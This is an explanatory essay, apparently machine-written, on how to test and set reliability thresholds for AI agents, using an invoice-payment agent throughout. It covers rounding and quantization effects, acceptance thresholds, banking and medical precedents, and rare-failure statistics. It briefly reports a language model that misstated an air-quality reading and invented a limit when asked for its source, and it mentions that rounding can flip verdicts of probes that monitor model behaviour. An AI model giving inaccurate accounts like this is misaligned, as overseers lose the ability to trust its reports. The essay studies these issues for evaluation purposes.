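After a Patriot battery had run for about 20 hours, the target was outside the search area. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The Patriot's designers had expected it to operate for only a few hours in one place.

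Two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli recordings that showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials changed the software but did not work out how long a battery could run safely. They told users only that "very long run times" could cause a problem. The new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

A backtest that clears an agent's memory before every case can't reveal an error that grows as the agent runs. If the invoice agent keeps a running total of what each supplier has billed, testers should also let it process months of invoices without a restart and compare its totals with the exact sums.

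Rounding can also distort the difference between two numbers. Gittings (1991), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found this in US consumer price figures for the 1960s after statisticians had rescaled them. For example, an index of 30.0, rounded to one decimal place, can't show a change smaller than 0.33%. A true rise of 0.2% will appear as either 0.33% or no change.

### Rounding inside the model

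Rounding can affect a language model even when the figures it receives are exact, because the model produces each answer through billions of multiplications and additions. The hardware rounds their results, and the number format determines by how much.

| Format | Total bits | Bits for the fraction | Gap between neighbouring values near 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 32 | 23 | 0.001 |
| fp16 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
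| bf16 | 16 | 7 | 64 |

The last column only illustrates how coarse each format is. A model receives "$10,020" as pieces of text, so bf16 doesn't just round it to the nearest multiple of 64. Despite its coarser steps, bf16 is popular because it covers a much wider range than fp16, which can't hold numbers above 65,504.

Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 then rounds to 1,010. On a graphics chip, the order can depend on the batch size, the number of requests the chip processes together. The same request may therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how many others the chip processes with it.

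These differences usually have no visible effect. A model scores every possible next token and, at a temperature of zero, picks the one with the highest score. But if "pay" and "hold" have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. The model then continues from that token, so the rest of its answer may change too.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often this happens in three small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri ran the same texts in batches of 4, 8 and 16 and always chose the highest-scoring token. Under bf16, changing only the batch size changed the first token in 2.1% of texts, and by the twentieth token the two runs had different tokens in 25%. The figures for fp16 were 0.4% and 3.6%. Under fp32, no tokens differed at any of the positions checked.

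Runs can differ in wording and still lead to the same decision. Khatri also tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal values, for instance to monitor its behaviour. At the twentieth token, a probe's verdict changed between runs in 0.15% of cases where the runs had produced the same tokens and in 12.9% of cases where they had not. Overall, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy changed by only 0.31 points.

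The study used ordinary text without the usual chat formatting, and it generated only 20 tokens per text. An agent writes far more, so rounding has more chances to change what it writes. But an agent with a clear reason to hold an invoice may still reach the same decision, even if the text leading up to it changes.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked at longer tasks, comparing a model's verdicts on whole episodes in different number formats. The bf16 verdicts matched the fp32 verdicts in 88.4% of episodes, and the fp16 verdicts matched them in 89.6%, so arithmetic alone changed about one in ten. The researchers had set a threshold of 95% agreement in advance, so they ran the study in fp32. This limited the size of the models they could test, because it needs twice as much memory as the 16-bit formats.

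### Rounding the weights

Operators often also round a model's weights (its parameters) to save memory, which is called quantization. Four bits can store at most 16 values, so the step between neighboring values is large. One method uses seven steps on each side of zero and sets the step to one-seventh of the largest weight in a group, ignoring sign. If the largest weight is 10 instead of 1, the step grows from one-seventh to ten-sevenths, and every weight between about -0.71 and 0.71 becomes zero. Using small groups, each with its own step, limits the error that one large weight can cause.

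Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, counted how many of a model's decisions change when its weights are rounded. Their model, Laya, has 421 million parameters. It reads a text, a question and several options, and gives each option a probability without generating text. They compared its choices on 2,294 items after rounding with its choices in 32-bit floating point (fp32).

| | Decisions changed, of 2,294 |
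|---|---|
| fp32 with other batch sizes or another order | 0 |
| fp16 arithmetic | 2 |
| bf16 arithmetic | 21 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 34 |
| Weights rounded to 6 bits | 70 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 253 |

The 4-bit version used a separate step size for each group of 32 weights. On a subset of 1,494 items, it changed 5.5% of decisions, while using one step size for each whole table of weights changed 76%.

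Of the 253 changes, 171 were on 800 exam-style questions unlike anything in the model's training. Laya answered only 37% of these questions correctly, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Its top two options were also often close in probability. The first was less than 2.7 times as likely as the second on 59% of these questions, compared with 4% of items of the kinds it had been trained on. The 4-bit version changed 21.4% of decisions on the exam questions but only 4.3% on the familiar items. Among the 171 changes, 52 turned a right answer into a wrong one and 48 did the reverse, so comparing accuracy would have shown almost no difference.

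An invoice company might therefore catch many of these flips by sending low-confidence cases to its clerks. But Laya is a small model that makes one decision at a time, and language models wrote its familiar test items. An agent's confidence may also be a much worse guide, as the Princeton team found.

The results show that testers should run an agent with the same number format and weights it will use in practice. If the company rents its model, the provider may change either without notice. In 2025, a precision fault at Anthropic affected the answers users received.

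### Approximate figures in text

People also round numbers when they write, so an agent has to judge whether "about 1,000" agrees with 1,025. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested this by asking language models to fact-check claims against given evidence. In one test, they rounded a number in a true claim and added "about", so that "1,025 dollars" became "about 1000 dollars". They checked the altered claims by hand.

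In tests without worked examples in the instructions, accuracy fell in all 11 model settings, from a drop of 0.9 points for GPT-5 to 22.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Writing numbers as words, such as "twelve" for "12", had much less effect, ranging from a 2.9-point fall to a 7.6-point rise. This suggests that the loss of precision, rather than the change of wording, caused most of the drop in accuracy.

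The smaller falls in accuracy are weak evidence that rounding has an effect. Aarnes and Setty measured accuracy before rounding on 260 true claims but could round only 170 of them. If those 170 were slightly harder than the rest, accuracy would have fallen even without rounding.

Another version makes the claim false by changing the figure, for example from "1,025 dollars" to "about 1200 dollars". Together, the two tests show whether a model is too strict or too lenient.

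| | True approximations accepted | False approximations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 94% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash would hold too many good invoices because of a rounded figure on the delivery note, while GPT-4o mini would miss more real shortages. Both models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. The acceptable margin also depends on the goods, since "about 1,000" may be fine for screws but not for laptops.

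### Are there direct tests on agents?

Few researchers seem to have given agents rounded inputs and counted the decisions that changed. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a related test, but its model only predicts labels for rows of a table. Rounding every input to one, four or eight decimal places had no effect on the model's overall performance. This is reassuring for such predictions, but a few near a cut-off could still have changed without altering the overall result.

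Other studies of noisy numbers make different changes. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2025) added irrelevant sentences containing numbers to maths problems. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) shifted dollar amounts by 15% to 40% to see how errors spread between cooperating agents. A 15% shift would change $10,020 by about $1,500, whereas rounding it to the nearest $100 would change it by $20.

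The size of a rounding error may also be a poor guide to its effect on a language model. *MoMaTune* (2026) calls a model "digit-blind" if its internal representation of a record moves about as much whichever digit changes. In such a model, a change of one cent could move the representation about as much as a change of $1,000. This measure covers only the representation, so it doesn't show how many decisions would change.

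The simplest protection is to let ordinary code compare the exact figure with the cut-off. *An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems* (2026) describes switching to this method after a language model made mistakes comparing air-quality readings with limits. In one case, the model reported a reading of 0.64 parts per million, below a limit of 0.8, when the reading was 1.25 and the limit 0.102. After it was told to cite the source of each limit, it invented another limit. The paper presents these as examples from development, not as a controlled test.

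In the invoice example, the payment software could read the exact amount from the invoice record and require the second signature itself. The agent's rounding would then not affect whether a second signature is required, but the agent would still have to judge whether a delivery note for "about 1,000 units" supports a bill for 1,025.

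## How accurate is accurate enough?

Once the company knows how often its agent makes mistakes, it has to decide whether that is good enough. It can set an accuracy threshold by working out what errors cost, by comparing the agent with the clerks it would replace, or by using the number a regulator or contract requires. The same agent can pass under one of these methods and fail under another.

### What an error costs

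Suppose it costs $c_r$ to have a clerk review a decision, and $c_e$ if a wrong decision goes through. If the agent has a probability $p$ of being wrong, acting without review costs $p\,c_e$ on average. A review costs $c_r$ whether or not the agent was right. Assuming that the clerk corrects every error, acting without review is cheaper when

$$p\,c_e<c_r\quad\text{or}\quad p<\frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

With a review cost of $5 and an error cost of $500, the limit is 1%. Applied to the 2,000 test invoices, where a held invoice costs one review and a bad payment costs $500, the same prices give these totals:

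| | Reviews | Bad invoices paid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks review everything | 2,000 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Software pays everything | 0 | 12 | $6,000 |
| Agent pays or holds | 48 | 2 | $1,240 |

Running the agent on GPT-6 Astra would add about $2,200, based on Koc and colleagues' cost estimate, but it would still be the cheapest option. The calculation doesn't use the model's 98% accuracy, because holding a good invoice by mistake costs only $5, while making a bad payment costs $500.

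If clerks catch only a share $q$ of errors, a review is worth less and the limit rises to $c_r/(q\,c_e)$. If they catch two-thirds of bad invoices, for example, the limit rises from 1% to 1.5%.

The limit on the error rate falls as invoices get larger. If a bad payment loses the whole amount, the limit is 0.05% for a $10,000 invoice and 0.01% for a $50,000 one. Two of the 1,952 invoices the agent paid were bad, a rate of 0.1%, and the upper end of the 95% interval is about 0.37%. At 0.37%, paying without review makes sense only for invoices below about $1,350. A single accuracy threshold would therefore be too strict for small invoices or too lax for large ones.

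The rule is also based only on average losses. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing $500,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $500, although the larger loss might ruin the company. If it could, the company needs a separate limit on the worst loss, such as a cap on what the agent can pay in a day.

### Better than the clerks?

Costs are often hard to estimate, so it may be easier to ask whether the agent does better than the people it would replace. This requires testing both on the same cases and scoring them against reference answers that don't come from those people.

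Suppose the clerks held eight of the 12 bad invoices, as in the earlier example, and the agent held the same eight and two more. Their results differ only on those two invoices. If the agent and the clerks were equally good, the same side would have held both about half the time, so the result is very weak evidence that the agent is better.

Beating people can also be too low a bar. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eyes of people with diabetes found on average 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that a detailed reading of photographs would find. A system that missed half the cases would still beat the doctors in two of those studies.

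### Sending doubtful cases to a person

An agent that falls short of a threshold on all cases may meet it on the ones it decides alone. If its overall error rate is $e$, and it refers a fraction $f$ of cases that contains a share $s$ of its errors, the error rate on the rest is

$$\frac{e\,(1-s)}{1-f}$$

Suppose the company wants 99.5% accuracy on the decisions that nobody reviews. The agent makes 40 errors in 2,000 invoices and refers the 200 it is least sure of for review. If those 200 include 32 of the errors, it makes 8 errors on the other 1,800 and reaches 99.6%. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the 200 will include about four errors, and accuracy on the rest will stay at 98%.

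The number that matters here is how often a right decision gets a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. The Princeton team found that this happened about 64% of the time on average and 54% of the time for the most accurate agent. The table applies both figures, and a much higher one, to the invoice agent. It assumes that the ratings of right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width.

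| Right decision rated higher | Errors caught by referring 10% | Accuracy on the rest | Share to refer for 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 13% | 98.1% | practically all |
| 64% | 22% | 98.3% | about 98% |
| 90% | 68% | 99.3% | about 17% |

With ratings as poor as those in the Princeton study, the company would have to review almost every invoice. It might do better with signals from outside the agent, such as a new bank account or an amount far above the supplier's usual bill.

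In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a test around the cost of referring cases for review. They set a target for the agent and its reviewers together, find the cheapest review policy that meets it on one set of cases, then check the unchanged policy on cases kept back. In their example, 16 agents answered questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence rating, and the policy determined which verdicts went to a clinician.

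GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of the 750 cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed 39.2% of cases reviewed and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. GPT-5.4 therefore needed 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases, even though it was slightly more accurate.

Both shares are surprisingly large. If clinicians corrected every error they saw, reviewing a random 12% of cases would bring GPT-5.4 to 76% accuracy. The procedure must therefore use a lower correction rate, require a wide margin for chance, or both. The ranking of the two agents is also specific to one kind of policy and one target, and a hospital would presumably want accuracy far above 76%.

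An agent can also meet an accuracy threshold by referring most cases to the clerks. If it refers everything except the simplest 5% of invoices, it could be almost perfect on that 5% and save the clerks very little work. A threshold for unreviewed decisions therefore needs a limit on referrals too.

### Leaving a margin for luck

A score of 98% on 2,000 invoices has a 95% interval of about 97.3% to 98.5%. If the threshold is 98%, this score doesn't establish that the agent meets it, because an agent with a true accuracy of 97.5% would score at least 98% about one time in twelve.

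The safer rule is to require the lower end of the interval to be above the threshold. On 2,000 invoices, that allows at most 27 errors, a score of about 98.7%. An agent that is exactly 98% accurate in the long run would then pass only about 2% of the time. However, some agents that are good enough will also fail. One with a true accuracy of 99% would pass about 95% of the time, but one with 98.5% would fail more often than not. Testing on more cases lets more good agents pass without letting more bad ones pass.

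Twelve bad invoices are too few to measure sensitivity, the share of bad invoices the agent catches, with much precision. The agent caught 10 of the 12, and the lower end of the confidence interval is 52%. Even 12 out of 12 would give a lower end of only about 74%, so no result on these invoices could show that the agent catches 80% of bad ones.

### The Basel traffic light

Bank supervisors have dealt with the same trade-off since the 1990s. Each day, a bank's risk model estimates how much the bank might lose, a figure called value-at-risk. If the model is sound, losses exceed this estimate on only 1% of days. Supervisors count these days, called exceptions, over 250 trading days (about a year), and expect a sound model to average 2.5.

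The current rules are in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in force since January 2023. They sort the results into zones, and the middle zone, often called yellow, is now called amber. The committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities used to set the zones.

| Zone | Exceptions | Capital multiplier | Chance if coverage is 99% | Chance if coverage is 98% |
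|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

The multiplier helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. The supervisor imposes a higher requirement in the amber zone. In the red zone, the multiplier rises automatically, and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model.

The probabilities come from the binomial distribution. A sound model leaves the green zone with probability

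$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{250}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{250-k}\approx 10.8\%$$

A model that covers only 98% of days has twice as many exceptions as it should. It stays in the green zone with probability

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{250}{k}\,0.02^k\,0.98^{250-k}\approx 43.9\%$$

The test wrongly flags one sound model in nine and misses almost half of the models with twice the permitted exceptions (98% coverage). Moving the limit makes one error rarer and the other more common. If only seven or more exceptions counted against a model, supervisors would wrongly question just 1.4% of sound models, but they would accept 76.4% of models with 98% coverage. The Basel Committee rejected a single cut-off for this reason. A result in the amber zone is plausible for both sound and unsound models, so the supervisor is meant to ask for more information before acting.

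A bank has only about 250 trading days a year, but a company can audit more invoices than that. Under the Committee's method for other sample sizes, the green zone for 2,000 cases would end at 27 errors. A system with 99% accuracy would fall outside the zone about 5% of the time, and one with 98% accuracy would fall inside it only about 2% of the time.

These figures assume that exceptions are independent, although in a market crisis a bank may have several in one week.

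The Basel rules also count a day with missing figures as an exception. An invoice company could similarly count every case without a usable decision as an error, which would remove the temptation to let software fill in "pay" in those cases.

### An eye test with limits fixed in advance

IDx-DR was the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites in 2017. Ordinary clinic staff took the pictures after four hours of training. A specialist reading centre supplied the reference answers, using separate images taken by expert photographers.

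The researchers agreed on limits with the FDA beforehand, and a contractor kept the software locked so that the company behind it couldn't change it during the trial.

| | Limit set in advance | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 87.2% | 81.8%–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3%–92.7% |

These results include statistical adjustments. The raw counts were 173 of 198 people with the disease (87.4%) and 556 of 621 without it (89.5%).

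The lower end of the interval is above the limit for specificity but not for sensitivity. The trial still succeeded under its own rules, because its statistical test compared sensitivity with 75% and specificity with 77.5%. The published limits of 85% and 82.5% were the performance the researchers had planned for when they chose the trial's size. IDx-DR would have had to find about 180 of the 198 cases, or 91%, for the lower end for sensitivity to exceed 85%. A report that a system "exceeded 85%" may refer only to the score, so it is worth checking whether the interval did too.

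The reading centre had no complete grading for 40 people. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with the lower end of the confidence interval at 76.7%. Both figures are below 85% but above the 75% threshold used in the statistical test.

IDx-DR also refers cases, in effect, when it reports that the images aren't good enough. It did this for 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease. According to the FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, clinics should retest such patients at once or send them to an eye specialist. The 87.2% figure excludes these people, so it describes patient care fairly only if clinics follow that instruction.

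The trial had too few people with the disease, a shortage like the one in the invoice test. Partway through, the researchers began recruiting people with higher blood sugar, who were more likely to have the disease, and corrected the specificity for this change. Sensitivity was 87% in clinics, compared with 97% in an earlier laboratory test of a nearly identical system, which is another example of a system doing worse in use. The system's maker funded the trial, and the lead researcher was a director and shareholder of the company, which makes the locked software and outside graders more important.

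### What laws and supervisors require

The FDA did not turn the limits for IDx-DR into a general standard. Its rules for later software of this kind require developers to report sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results, each with a confidence interval, but set no minimum for any of them.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. It calls for an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and developers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. It sets no figure, so the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and on technical standards. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

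In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the guidance American banks had used since 2011. Their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, including by backtesting, and having independent experts challenge the model. It leaves the performance thresholds to each bank. The guidance is not enforceable, so supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

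A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a credit-scoring formula but not an agent that approves loans. The Federal Reserve adds that banks should still use their general risk management to choose controls for such tools. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the agencies' plan to request information about banks' use of AI, including agents. For now, a bank that wants an accuracy threshold for its agent has to set one itself.

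The Basel test is unusual in specifying exact counts. This is possible because value-at-risk has a built-in target of 1% and an outcome that is known the next day, whereas few decisions by AI agents have a built-in target or an outcome known so soon.

### What companies do in practice

Published accounts of deployed agents describe human checks much more than minimum scores. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents in pilot or full use. They found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work, and 68% let it take at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Three-quarters of teams used no formal benchmark, partly because no suitable one existed, and relied instead on expert feedback or on comparing versions of the agent on live users.

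Some teams deployed an agent to their own employees first, where mistakes did less harm. In effect, they applied the cost rule without doing the calculation. The researchers recruited largely through their professional networks and finished in November 2025, so the percentages may not hold for companies in general or for today's agents.

Surveys also suggest that managers restrict what an agent may do instead of requiring a particular score. Fortune (2025) reports on a survey of 603 business and technology leaders, in which 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks. *Bounded Autonomy*, by the software marketplace G2, reports that 54% of organisations mainly had people review exceptions, and that sensitive work required human approval in 77% of cases. Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026) describes a survey about handling computer incidents,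 in which only 8.5% of respondents wanted an agent to resolve an incident alone and have people check afterwards, while 30.5% wanted it to alert a person, who would decide what to do.

Other companies are giving agents more freedom. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports on a June 2026 survey of 157 people at companies with at least 100 employees. Two-thirds said their companies already let some software changes go live without human review or were working towards it. Half said their companies had released an agent or another language-model feature that passed internal tests and then failed with a customer. The respondents chose to take part, so these shares are rough.

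That half is also hard to interpret. An agent that meets a 98% threshold will still get about 20 of every 1,000 cases wrong, so a company with many customers should expect a visible failure even if its test was perfect. The survey would need to compare the failure rate in use with the rate in testing to show whether the tests were at fault.

### Should agents have to meet a minimum reliability score?

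In *New Paper*, the Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for stricter rules. They propose that companies set reliability thresholds for an agent to meet before it leaves the sandbox, much as an aircraft must be certified before it enters service. The thresholds would be lower for a coding assistant whose work a person reviews than for an agent that acts alone. The researchers think an agent acting alone where the stakes are high needs to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before unpredictable errors stop mattering.

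They don't derive that range, but under the cost rule, a limit of 99.9% makes sense if an error costs 1,000 times as much as a review, and 99.999% if it costs 100,000 times as much. If a review costs $5, those errors would cost $5,000 and $500,000, which is plausible for large payments but excessive for small ones. A perfect score on the 2,000 invoices wouldn't establish even 99.9% accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they could be wrong, since agents would be fully reliable in three years if reliability kept rising in a straight line. They doubt that it will, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the one from 90% to 99%.

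The main objection to a minimum score is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people work to raise it. Developers could raise an agent's consistency by making it fail the same tasks every time, or its robustness by making it ignore its inputs. A single average makes this easier because it can hide a low score. An agent that scores 0.95 for consistency, 0.95 for robustness and 0.60 for predictability averages 0.83, the same as one that scores 0.83 on all three, but its low predictability may make it useless for deciding which invoices to refer.

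Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which researchers there sent to a US standards agency, recommends separate thresholds for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, chosen to suit the use. It also points out that industries such as aviation have long considered a single performance number insufficient. Yet the researchers also publish an overall reliability score and plan a public "reliability index", and readers are likely to remember the single number.

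The researchers also want developers to optimise for reliability. Princeton University's *Key Findings* treats recent gains in calibration and safety as evidence that deliberate work on a measure improves it. But while calibration improved, agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures stagnated, and on some tasks it got worse. This is what we would expect if the objection is right, since calibration can improve without agents getting better at spotting errors.

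Separate minimums are therefore safer than an average, as long as one of them is for accuracy and the developers haven't seen the test cases. For the invoice agent, the company could set a maximum rate of bad payments for each size of invoice, a minimum sensitivity and a maximum share of invoices referred.

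## How many past cases would it take to rule out a rare failure?

A company can set a limit for any kind of bad payment, but a test can only check limits on failures common enough to appear in it. Suppose the agent handled 2,000 past invoices without sending money to an account that wasn't the supplier's. The operators still need to know how often it might make that mistake in future.

If the true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

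$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, 2,000 cases without a failure give an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate. If a vendor sold the agent to many companies that together receive 500,000 invoices a year, a rate of 0.15% would mean 750 misdirected payments a year. The real number could be far lower, or zero, but 2,000 cases are too few to tell.

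A test is also likely to find nothing even if the agent does have a rare failure. If the agent misdirects one payment in 10,000, which is 50 a year for this vendor, a test on 2,000 invoices will miss the problem 82% of the time. Similarly, a test on a million replayed conversations would miss a one-in-10-million failure about 90% of the time.

To show that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 cases without a failure. A company with 500 invoices a month would take 50 years to collect them. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 cases. Even an agent with a true failure rate of one in a million would have about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 300,000 cases.

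Running 300,000 attempts with GPT-6.1 Sol would cost $57,000, at Koc and colleagues' estimate of $0.19 per attempt. But having a clerk check every decision, at $5 each, would cost $1.5 million.

### Why similar cases count for less

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 2,000 invoices come from 40 suppliers, each of which sent 50 invoices in its own layout, and the agent misreads account numbers only on certain layouts. The test then covers only 40 layouts, so the upper bound on the share of layouts that cause errors is about 7%.

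Usually the cases in a group are only partly alike. A common approximation from survey statistics is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of cases in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between failures within a group. With groups of 50 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 2,000 invoices are worth about 339 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.15% to 0.9%. A test with no failures can't reveal $\rho$, so testers have to estimate it from more common errors or guess.

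Running each of the 2,000 invoices 150 times would give 300,000 results, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, as they did in the ShellBench study. Reruns can expose random failures on these invoices, but not a failure on a layout that isn't among them.

The test cases must also resemble future ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. An agent's clean record at one company is therefore weak evidence that it will be reliable at a company with different suppliers.

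### The limits for aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, between failures. Running 10,000 copies at once would take about 114 years to produce one expected failure.

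Littlewood and Strigini note that even the required rate of one failure per billion hours leaves about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, because the fleet flies for so many hours.

Systems that make fewer decisions are easier to test. Butler and Finelli's flight computer handles ten inputs a second. If it handled one a day and each input took a tenth of a second to test, the whole test would take 1.3 years. An invoice agent has the same advantage, because many copies can work through old invoices at once. But as Butler and Finelli point out, testers must also check each answer, which often takes longer than running the program.

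Fixing faults as they appear lowers the failure rate more and more slowly, because the most frequent faults show up first and those that remain take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini show this slowdown with data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio had risen to 70. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a long clean record from before the fix may no longer apply.

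Very reliable software does exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence of their reliability came from years of use in many places, so it wasn't available when the first switch went into service.

### What 271 million driverless miles can show

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The table shows how many miles a fleet would have to drive to meet each of three goals with 95% confidence.

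| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than people's, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Estimate a rate like people's to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower than people's | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to get about 275 million miles. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

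Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has almost reached the lowest mileage figure for deaths. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

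Waymo's model of human drivers predicts 58 serious crashes, while the published differences imply about three. The exact 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so chance alone is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the reduction. The larger uncertainty is whether 58 is the right comparison.

Waymo did the calculation itself and added an allowance, which Clubic puts at 32%, for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 75%. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that the comparison leaves out motorways, covers places with almost no snow and doesn't adjust for the time of day. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the figures for human drivers include old cars, so automatic emergency braking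 may explain much of the gap. That is a good objection to the claim that the software drives better than a person in an equally modern car, though it matters less to a pedestrian.

Independent evidence also comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, which studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

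There is much less evidence about deaths. The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Waymo's car may not have been to blame, but the national figure of 1.09 counts deaths regardless of blame.

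With one death in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the national rate. At the national rate, we would expect about three deaths over this distance, but would see one or none about 20% of the time. The mileage is therefore still too low to show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. The national rate is also a rough benchmark for city streets, because it includes rural roads and motorways.

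Waymo's low number of serious crashes makes a high death rate less likely, but only if deaths are about the same share of serious crashes for Waymo as for human drivers. A rare software fault at high speed could make that share higher for Waymo.

Strigini points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the mileage argument also assumes the system and its use stay the same. Waymo's total goes back to 2019 and covers many versions of its software. In May 2026 the company paused its motorway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. The combined record describes the cars of the past seven years, which may be better or worse than the current version.

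### Testing more of the dangerous cases

Since waiting for enough ordinary cases takes so long, testers can choose cases where the failure is more likely. This is called stratified sampling when they divide the cases into groups and sample each group separately. For example, if 1% of the vendor's invoices ask for payment to a new account, testers could pick 1,000 of these and 1,000 others.

| | Share of all invoices | Tested | Misdirected payments | Contribution to overall rate |
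|---|---|---|---|---|
| New account | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| Account on file | 99% | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

The agent fails on 1% of the new-account invoices, which make up 1% of all invoices, so its estimated overall failure rate is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. A random sample of 2,000 invoices would have included only about 20 new-account invoices and probably no failures.

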